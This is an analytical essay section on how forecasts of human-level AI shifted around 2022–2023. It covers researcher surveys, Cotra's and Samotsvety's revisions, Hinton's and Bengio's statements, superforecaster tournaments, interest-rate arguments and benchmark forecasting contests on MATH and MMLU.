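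Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations without settling on one. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference alone can't explain much of the gap. If HLMI has a 30% chance within 20 years when science continues normally, and FAOL amounts to the same thing, then an overall chance of 2% would imply at most a 7% chance that science continues normally, which very few AI researchers can believe.

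The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for "all jobs" than people who are asked about "every task" without examples. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they thought about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

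If the examples caused the difference, the HLMI date may be too early, because respondents did not think about the hardest tasks. One result from the 2023 survey supports this. Respondents who considered long-standing unsolved math problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, expected AI to need 27 years to solve one. The group's 50% date for HLMI was 24 years away, even though HLMI includes that task and every other task.

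Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated that pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But this method assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far. Each projection also covers only one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one.

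There is no good reason to treat either date as what AI researchers "really" think. Adamczewski found that the press and other writers report the HLMI date far more often than the other. Readers who have seen only that date will think researchers as a group expect AI to replace human labour sooner than they actually do. The choice of date matters less for the change between 2022 and 2023, since both forecasts moved earlier by about a third of the remaining wait.

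### Adamczewski's single curve

To resolve the two conflicting dates, Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast. It gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting 2048 and 2103 instead of 2073, so that readers see a range.

Adamczewski also replaced the mean with the median, taking the middle respondent's probability for each future year instead of the average of all of them. This greatly reduces the influence of a minority with extreme views. On the occupation question, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%, so the average is close to almost nobody's answer. Median curves start lower than average curves and finish higher, which makes the forecasts look more certain. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

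Adamczewski also criticizes the gamma curves. A curve with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. When the original method couldn't fit all three, it tended to match two and fit the 10% or the 90% point poorly. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He used flexible curves that pass through every point and found that the poor fits had little effect on the published dates for the group as a whole.

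The choice of average matters more for the early years. The original HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 17 years before the combined curve does, partly because the combined curve includes the occupation answers and partly because it uses the median. In the raw fixed-years answers, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, but the median was 10%, because at least 15% of respondents gave a chance of 50% or more. A minority who expect HLMI very soon therefore raise the survey's short-range probabilities considerably. Citing the 10% chance by 2027 as the typical researcher's view overstates how widespread that view is.

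Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 round, so his dates can't show how much forecasts changed. His 2073 date and the 2060 date from 2022 come from different questions and methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that timelines lengthened. His median curve is steeper around its midpoint than the published ones, so applying his method to the 2022 answers would probably show a smaller shift in the 50% date than the published curves do.

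### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and the date for FAOL had moved to 2098, 18 years earlier.

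The researchers' timelines kept shortening, but more slowly. Their HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, then another five years earlier in the following fourteen months. This brought it closer to the Metaculus date for general AI, which moved slightly later between the spring of 2023 and December 2024. About ten years still separated the two dates, but the milestones differ too much for that gap to mean much.

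Portfolio describes the whole series as a fall from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. These figures are years remaining, so eight years of the 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, and nearly all of that movement came after the summer of 2022.

The fourth round has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts also still can't explain the gap between the two milestones, which narrowed to 56 years.

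The survey probably also includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Those companies have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants, so fewer of their staff are invited. If these researchers expect faster progress than their academic colleagues do, the 2042 estimate is later than a full census would give, and the survey results understate how much timelines have shortened since 2022.

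## Which forecasters revised their timelines, and which did not?

The forecast from a survey or a crowd can change because different people take part, so the clearest evidence that people changed their minds comes from forecasters who gave dates more than once. In 2022 or 2023, Cotra, the forecasting group Samotsvety, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all moved their dates earlier, some by a decade or more. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions, still gave late dates in 2022 and seem to have moved them only afterwards. Some people who already had short timelines did not change their dates after trying ChatGPT.

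### Cotra's median: from 2050 to 2040

Cotra did most of the work on her biological anchors report between May 2019 and July 2020, and at the end of that period her own median for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she published new approximate dates.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2022 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 6 years earlier |
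| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years earlier |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 14 years earlier |

Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI moved earlier, and her probability of arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She published this revision three months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not cause it.

Some of her reasons were new observations. In 2020 she had given an 80% chance that scaling up the techniques of the day would eventually produce a transformative system. Two more years of successful scaling raised her confidence only modestly, because she had expected it. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions, but she wasn't sure how much that should change her view. She also corrected her report's estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In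 her model that amount doubles every two and a half years, so the error equaled about eight years of hardware progress. Correcting it moved her arrival date by less than that, because she also expected spending to grow and algorithms to improve.

Cotra ranked a lower bar for "transformative" first among her reasons. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), she had defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. While writing her report, she assumed this would take a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, for example, AI developers that made the field ten times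 faster would reduce that to one year.

Her two medians therefore refer to somewhat different systems. If the feedback is as fast as in her example, the difference hardly matters, because the AI scientist follows within about a year. If the feedback is slow, part of the ten-year shift comes from her choice of an easier target. One reader of her update thought it might well be slow, because large experiments depend more on computing power than on labour, and replacing the humans would not make the computers run faster.

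Her other main reasons were old arguments that she had reconsidered. In her model, the compute needed for training depends heavily on how long a system must work at a task before it gets feedback. In 2020 she thought a transformative system would have to be good at learning new skills, and that each practice example of this might last hours. Over the next two years she saw little evidence that such training had come to need less compute, but she decided that an AI could automate AI research without this ability. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, and to the chance that profits from early systems would attract more research money.

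Language models had found fewer commercial uses than she expected, and new research on scaling had shown that large models need more training data than she had assumed in her report. Both were reasons for later dates, but she judged them weaker than the reasons for shortening her timelines.

Cotra didn't say how many years each reason contributed, but she listed them roughly in order of importance, and she put the lower bar and her rethinking about training before anything she had observed. So most of her revision probably came from thinking longer about the question. That can be a good reason to revise, but readers who treat the ten-year shift as a measure of how surprising AI progress was between 2020 and 2022 will overestimate the surprise.

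The direction of Cotra's revision deserves more trust than the exact figures. Readers noticed that her estimated chance of arrival rose by ten points up to 2026, by five over the next four years, and by twenty over the following six. It also rose by nearly four points a year just before 2040 and by one point a year afterwards. Cotra replied that spending on large models was growing too fast to continue for decades, so it made some sense to expect a period of unusually high risk followed by a quieter one. She also said that more reflection would probably shift the numbers.

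### Samotsvety's two rounds

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting platforms. In September 2022, its members published forecasts that gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100 (Samotsvety 2022). They met again on 21 January 2023, after Epoch asked for an update, and their average forecasts were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median date of 2041 (Samotsvety 2023). The probability they gave to AGI by about 2042 rose from roughly a third to roughly a half in four months.

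The two rounds combined the forecasts differently, but this explains almost none of the change between them. In 2022 the organizer dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, while the headline figures for 2023 are plain averages. Applying the 2022 method to the eight individual forecasts from 2023 gives about 64% by 2050 instead of 63%.

The change in definition is harder to discount. In 2022, Samotsvety defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. In 2023, it meant a system that could pass for a well-informed person with access to experts, even when judges tried to expose it. A system might pass that test before it transformed the world, which would make the 2023 dates earlier even if no forecaster had changed their mind. A system might also transform the economy while judges could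 still identify it, which would make the 2023 dates later. Samotsvety raised this second possibility and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. It is unclear which effect was larger.

The group gave three reasons for its higher numbers. First, members had spent more time on the arguments, including how much to distrust the selection of arguments that reached them. Second, they now relied less on base rates such as Laplace's rule and more on imagining AI progress year by year, with explicit probabilities for a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Only the third reason came from new developments in AI. Members had used the latest systems, watched other people build applications on them, and seen Microsoft negotiate to invest billions more in OpenAI.

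Changes in who took part are less of a concern here than on Metaculus, since nearly the same people forecast both times. But their good record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and they may have joined the exercise because AI already interested them. The 2022 round offers a partial check on this self-selection. Five of its eleven forecasters had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined the group. Those five gave a 26% chance within 20 years, slightly lower than the full group, and a 77% chance by 2100, slightly higher.

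Epoch AI rated the 2023 forecast best among those based on judgment, though the individual forecasters' medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

### Hinton and Bengio in their own words

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Their changes of mind in 2023 received far more attention than any forecasting group's.

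Hinton told CBS News in March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less", according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). After leaving Google in May, he told an interviewer that he used to think there were 30 to 50 years left. Technology Times quotes him as now expecting the critical moment in five to 20 years, though he did not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would surpass people. He cited the progress of the previous five years. He had long believed that artificial neural networks were inferior to brains, but what they could now do made him doubt it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

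Hinton gave his old forecast from memory, and his account of it changed between interviews, from 20–50 years to 30–50. His revised forecast was five to 20 years. If the first account is right, the two ranges meet at 20 years, so he might have moved by a few years or by several decades. His later statements don't make clear how far he moved. In a 2024 lecture, he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. Analytics India Magazine attributed the change to faster progress in AI, but if he had already put most of his probability on five to 20 years, an even chance within 20 is a later forecast. In 2025, according to PPC Land, he saw a good chance that it would take 10 years or less.

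In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recounts that he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but revised his estimate to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than the failures had, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamental change of design. He had also spent over two years on his own training method, which he thought might supply the missing reasoning. Other forecasters could try ChatGPT themselves, but they couldn't easily check this last piece of evidence.

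Taken literally, Bengio's new range is very narrow. It puts 90% of his probability between about 2028 and 2043 and leaves 10% for everything earlier, later or never. Samotsvety's members also thought AGI likely by mid-century, but the dates they gave for a 90% chance averaged 2164, and two of the eight gave no such date. Bengio (2023) used looser terms in his July testimony to the US Senate, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. For AI at least comparable to people on most cognitive tasks, his old range was a few decades to a century, and his new one was a few years to a couple of decades.

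Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other, which makes it less likely that one copied the other. But both were reacting to the same few systems, so their agreement supports the new dates less strongly than two separate bodies of evidence would.

### People who were already early, and sceptics

ChatGPT did not shorten everyone's timeline. *Updating my AI timelines* called it a stronger update than almost anything else from a language model, and leaned weakly towards transformative AI before 2039, barring a coordinated delay, a catastrophe or a basic mistake in the argument. One commenter, who had made essentially the same observations, already had a median between 2032 and 2042. ChatGPT raised this person's estimate of the danger but did not change the date. Kokotajlo also kept his median of 2027.

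A forecaster who had expected a capable chatbot at about this time had little reason to revise their timeline when one was released, though keeping it unchanged could easily look like stubbornness. The same release could justify a large revision by someone who had forecast that it was unlikely.

It is less clear whether LeCun revised his timeline. He is well known for arguing that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and people often count him among those who did not revise. But Bengio told the Senate that LeCun now shared his range of a few years to a couple of decades, and later gave a range of a few years to a few decades for all three laureates. Both accounts are Bengio's, so they show at most what he understood LeCun to believe. They are compatible with LeCun's scepticism, because someone can think that language models are the wrong route and still expect researchers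 to find the right one within 20 years. Bengio also thought that current systems lacked some aspects of reasoning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, offered in 2022 to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. The offer suggests only that he thought AGI was unlikely by that date. He could have moved his median forecast from 2080 to 2040 the following spring and still kept the bet open. Most public scepticism similarly rejects early dates without giving a median, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether sceptics as a group revised their timelines.

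### The superforecasters of 2022, and the panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that passes four tests very similar to those in Metaculus's general question, but without the robot. The table gives the median answers from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

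| Forecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Around 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom. On the tournament's last day, the Metaculus median for its own question was 2040, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' median for an easier milestone. Four months of argument did little to bring the two sides' forecasts closer. For the date of advanced AI, the spread among superforecasters' medians shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts' medians grew by 35%.

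The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its results can't show whether superforecasters revised their timelines in response. In a follow-up survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A straight line between superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 would give about 42%. But the survey defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, so the lower figure is not clear evidence that they moved their timelines later.

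The difference probably comes from the question. The survey used a different definition and offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar found contradictions in its answers. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, although the second period includes the first. These forecasters may not have had settled views about AI to revise.

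In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when AGI would arrive, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

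The tournament answers can be converted to the same measure. In 2022, superforecasters gave about a 75% chance by 2100, and a straight line between their answers reaches half of that in about 2066. The experts' answers reach half of their 2100 figure in about 2049. On this rough comparison, superforecasters' dates moved nearly 20 years earlier between 2022 and 2026, while experts' dates hardly moved, so superforecasters went from having later dates than experts to having slightly earlier ones. The size of the shift is very uncertain because the people and the definitions both changed. A shift would be understandable, though, because the tournament's forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks.

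### What interest rates implied

Investors also make implicit forecasts. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates (the return on lending after inflation) to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have less reason too. If many savers expected either, lenders would demand a higher return. A standard textbook formula makes the connection explicit:

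*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction give a rate of 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, an economy that doubles every two and a half years, means growth of about 32% a year and a rate of 33%. Even if lenders were sure that such a boom would start only 15 years into a 30-year bond, the average rate over the bond's life would be about 18%. Long-term real rates in January 2023 were far lower, so either transformative AI was unlikely within a few decades or the market was wrong.

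The main reply is that the market could easily be wrong, because the usual way of correcting it works badly here. Prices reflect what well-informed traders know when those traders can profit from other people's mistakes. A trader who expects AGI in 15 years can bet that interest rates will rise, but may lose money for a decade before others agree. Any winnings would then be worth nothing if AI kills everyone, and little if it makes everyone rich. A few convinced traders also have too little money to move the government bond market.

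This reply is limited because the trader would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, which could be long before AGI arrives. Anyone who expected the world to change could also borrow at low rates now and spend the money. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that few wealthy investors were acting on short timelines in January 2023. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since most investors had probably never considered the question.

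### Who publishes a revision

Publicly known revisions are a selected sample, because people who reconsider their timelines and keep the same date usually don't write about it. Journalists then choose which revisions to report. When Bengio testified, the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that "a handful of prominent AI researchers" had moved up their timelines in six months, which is consistent with either a large shift across the field or almost none.

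Suppose 100 people reconsider their timelines in some year, and 50 move earlier and 50 later by similar amounts, so the average stays about the same. If 40% of the first group publish their new dates and only 10% of the second do, readers will see 20 revisions towards earlier dates and five towards later ones.

Some cases are more exposed to this problem than others. The press sought out Hinton and Bengio largely because they had changed their minds, and neither had an earlier precise, dated forecast on record. Samotsvety updated its forecast because Epoch asked it to, and would presumably have reported the result even if nothing had changed. Cotra wrote that no especially sharp change had prompted her, and that a couple of people had asked for her views. Social pressure may still have influenced her numbers. She thought fear of discrediting her earlier work might make her revise too little,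 but most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years nearly all the criticism she heard was that her timelines were too long.

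## What happened in 2022 and 2023 that could justify a revision?

Between January 2022 and March 2023, AI developers published results that forecasters later cited as reasons for earlier AGI dates. Most of the shift on Metaculus came before ChatGPT's release. The best evidence that the progress was surprising comes from a contest in which forecasters predicted in 2021 how AI would score on four benchmarks. AI beat two of those forecasts by wide margins. How much this should have changed a forecaster's date for AGI depended on what they had already expected.

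### From chain of thought to GPT-4

All the models described here are several generations old, so their scores are history and say little about what AI can do now.

In January 2022, it was unclear whether language models could reason through a problem in several steps, because making them bigger had done little for their arithmetic or logic. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. The largest models then solved more than twice as many of the school word problems in a test set called GSM8K. The examples didn't help models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The written steps seem to have mattered, because it didn't help to have a model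 write a row of dots before answering or give its reasoning only after the answer. Large models evidently had abilities that nobody had yet learned to use.

Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in March 2022, changed the accepted view of how to divide computing power between model size and training text. Researchers had believed since 2020 that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice came from extrapolating the early stages of training runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters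 and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%.

Chinchilla supported earlier dates because developers could get better models for the money they were already spending, but also later dates because very large models would need far more text than anyone had used. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens (fragments of words), 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

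Google's PaLM followed in April, with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Increasing the model's size helped more on some tasks than on others. The small, medium and large versions scored 4%, 33% and 57% on GSM8K, but only 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% on MATH, a much harder set of contest problems.

Two other releases that spring showed breadth more than reasoning. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also from April, made convincing pictures from written descriptions, which showed that recent progress extended beyond text. In May, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Until then, it had been unclear whether one set of parameters could cover such different tasks. Specialist systems could already do most of them, so Gato was better evidence about generality than about skill.

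At the end of June, Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported that the extra training raised PaLM's score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6%. Having the model solve each problem 64 times and taking its most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. The best score published before the paper was 6.9%. Taking the most common answer helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Minerva had no calculator, but Lewkowycz and colleagues marked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct. Minerva needed only suitable text and a few simple techniques, although many people had assumed that mathematics of this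 kind would need a new sort of system.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had built it from a model that finished training early that year, so the release revealed little about the limits of the technology. The open question had been whether the general public would find a chatbot useful.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed that larger models were still improving quickly. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, where human experts average about 90%. It also did far better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on school exams such as the SAT math section, but *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) notes that it ranked well below human experts on difficult competition problems.

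### What forecasters had expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group created MATH, wanted explicit forecasts of AI progress. In August 2021 he commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and it stayed open until the end of September. Entrants gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would achieve on MATH by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

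Two of the four benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two tested vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognize what is happening in a video. In the adversarial version of CIFAR-10, it must classify small photographs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The last column shows whether the score fell within the crowd's 90% interval, the range that should contain the result nine times out of ten.

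| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Progress was much faster than forecast on the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, slightly faster on video, and slower on altered photographs. If the forecast intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more results would have fallen outside them about one time in 20. The results were not fully independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the misses are weaker evidence against the forecasts than that figure suggests.

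The misses look larger when measured in years. The crowd had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in June 2025, so Minerva's result came three years early. In March 2022, Chinchilla beat the crowd's MMLU forecast for June 2023, which was 63.4%. Gopher had already passed the June 2022 forecast in December 2021, little more than two months after the contest closed.

Chance affected the MATH result. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd would have seemed slightly too optimistic. That would have been misleading too, because Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%, well above the forecast.

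*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluates only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. It reports that the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023, whereas the crowd had predicted about 21% and 63.4% in 2021. Some of the new forecasts made in the summer of 2022, after Minerva, were good. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74% for MATH, so progress there was a little slower than its users expected. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

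Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH the second time, with a median of 64.1%, but missed badly on MMLU again. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had called too low in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He noted that simply combining Chinchilla's results with Minerva's better ones on science and mathematics would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt attributed about eight points of the gain on MATH to training on step-by-step solutions, and about eleven to GPT-4's larger size and additional training text. On MMLU the gain came mainly from scale. Researchers knew about all these sources of improvement in July 2022. The second year's progress was fast, but forecasters who had learned from the first year could largely predict it.

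### Fast progress or poor forecasting?

The contest is weak evidence of surprising progress if its entrants did not try very hard, and the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and they may have known more about geopolitics than about AI.

Two other forecasts suggest that these problems don't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, who also entered the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit on width pushed the MMLU score outside his 90% interval. But he was 90% confident that Minerva's score would have exceeded his 95th percentile on MATH even without the limit. Lifland was a fairly typical entrant, finishing 70th of 146 according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software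 with no such limit. Minerva scored 50.3% four years before that date, which was around the 75th percentile of the 2026 forecast.

One commenter on Steinhardt's first report made the better objection that researchers in 2021 had tried only a few methods on MATH, and that scores on a new benchmark often jump once more people work on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had looked at that history would have given a large jump a real chance, even with no particular opinion about language models. This explains the miss on MATH better than the one on MMLU, where many groups had already tried and progress had been steadier.

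Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a separate set of 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Benchmark scores had again improved faster than forecasters expected, but other indicators, such as computing power, had not. The crowd's error was therefore specific to test scores, and a forecaster who treats it as a measure of how far AI in general exceeded expectations will revise too much.

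### From a test score to a date for AGI

Those who thought the results should shorten timelines argued that forecasters who made explicit near-term predictions had expected progress to be slower than it was, and that their long-range forecasts probably relied on the same intuitions. In 2022, one forecaster moved to a median of about 2050 and gave the MATH result as one reason, because it had forced them to adjust those intuitions.

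Another participant in that discussion suggested a different lesson from the same failure, which was that if detailed views about AI keep turning out wrong, forecasters should rely more on how long other ambitious technologies have taken. This approach gave the participant a median of roughly 35 years, before any adjustment for the speed of recent AI progress. Moving to such base rates can shorten or lengthen a timeline, depending on the forecaster's earlier estimate.

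The opposing view was that the results did not surprise people who already expected scaling to work. One defender argued that progress since 2020 had roughly matched the expectations of people at OpenAI and DeepMind whose timelines ended in the late 2020s, but also those of Cotra and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose timelines were about 30 years. If the defender was right, the progress was not evidence for either timeline over the other, because both groups had predicted it.

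The claim is hard to check because he was describing the companies' views from memory, and expecting scaling to work is much vaguer than expecting 50% on MATH by June 2022. Most of the AI-focused forecasters who wrote down numbers for MATH in 2021 were wrong. Results often seem predictable afterwards, so people who say they saw one coming deserve less credit if they left no dated forecast.

Both sides can still be right, because a result that surprises one forecaster may be what another expected. For example, GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU. Metaculus users had thought in July 2022 that such a score was quite likely, so it gave them little reason to revise, but Hypermind's forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely and had good reason to rethink how quickly language models improve. After revising, the two groups should have agreed more than before. One person who entered the contest had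 skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months, so he had even less to learn from the model's release.

If a forecaster thinks the main obstacle is getting AI to work reliably for weeks at a time, even a very surprising exam score should barely change their predicted date.

### Was ChatGPT new evidence?

People who followed the research closely had seen most of ChatGPT's abilities before its release. OpenAI already sold access to closely related models, and researchers had published those models' scores. Some people who had followed this work complained that the timeline revisions after ChatGPT were late. They argued that anyone who understood the earlier models should have expected ChatGPT and revised at once.

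A commenter on Leong's 2023 post replied that most people had no good way to judge the earlier claims, because news about AGI sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams and IBM had promoted Watson heavily before it disappointed. Outsiders could tell whether a model worked only by using it. This is a good defence of an outsider who revised in December 2022, but a weaker one of an AI researcher, who could have tried the earlier models or read the papers, though even Bengio changed his mind only after testing ChatGPT himself.

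The public's reaction to ChatGPT was new information even for people who knew exactly what the model could do. Its popularity weakened one of Cotra's reasons for later dates, the lack of commercial uses for language models. It also made large investments more likely, such as the Microsoft deal that influenced Samotsvety. ChatGPT therefore gave well-informed forecasters modest evidence about what AI could do and better evidence about future spending on improving it.

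### When Metaculus moved

Almost 14 of the 17 years' shift in the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI came before 19 June 2022, so Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were released later, could not have caused most of it. The median fell fastest in March and April, around the time of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, when many new forecasters were also joining. In the six months after 19 June, which included Minerva and the first nine days of ChatGPT, it moved only about 15 months earlier.

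ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have had more effect on the harder question, about the first general AI system. But about 17 years of the 26-year shift had occurred by November 2022, so the two releases can account for at most about a third of it.

The fall may have begun before any of the spring papers. Commenting on Leong's post, Gwern placed the harder question's turning point around December 2021. A turn in February or later would have made sense to him, given Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2, but he remembered nothing pivotal in December. Another commenter doubted that anyone could identify the month, because the forecasts were so noisy that some made in early 2022 predicted later dates than some made in late 2021. They suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible cause, since people had begun to discuss it on Twitter before the paper came out.

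Gopher, which DeepMind published in December 2021, is another candidate. Its MMLU score was already higher than Hypermind's forecasters had expected for June 2022. The timing fits Gwern's turning point well, but AI researchers publish so many papers that some notable result would probably have fit any month he picked.

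## Did events bear out the shorter forecasts?

Since 2023, AI has kept passing tests about as fast as people with shorter timelines expected, but this has settled very little about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated language models. By 2025, a large group of forecasters was predicting benchmark scores fairly well, and those with short timelines did no better than those with longer ones.

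### Which forecasts have come due

Almost every AGI date from the 2022 and 2023 forecasts is still in the future. The main exception is the Metaculus median for weakly general AI, which was January 2026 in the spring of 2023. The question was still open in July 2026.

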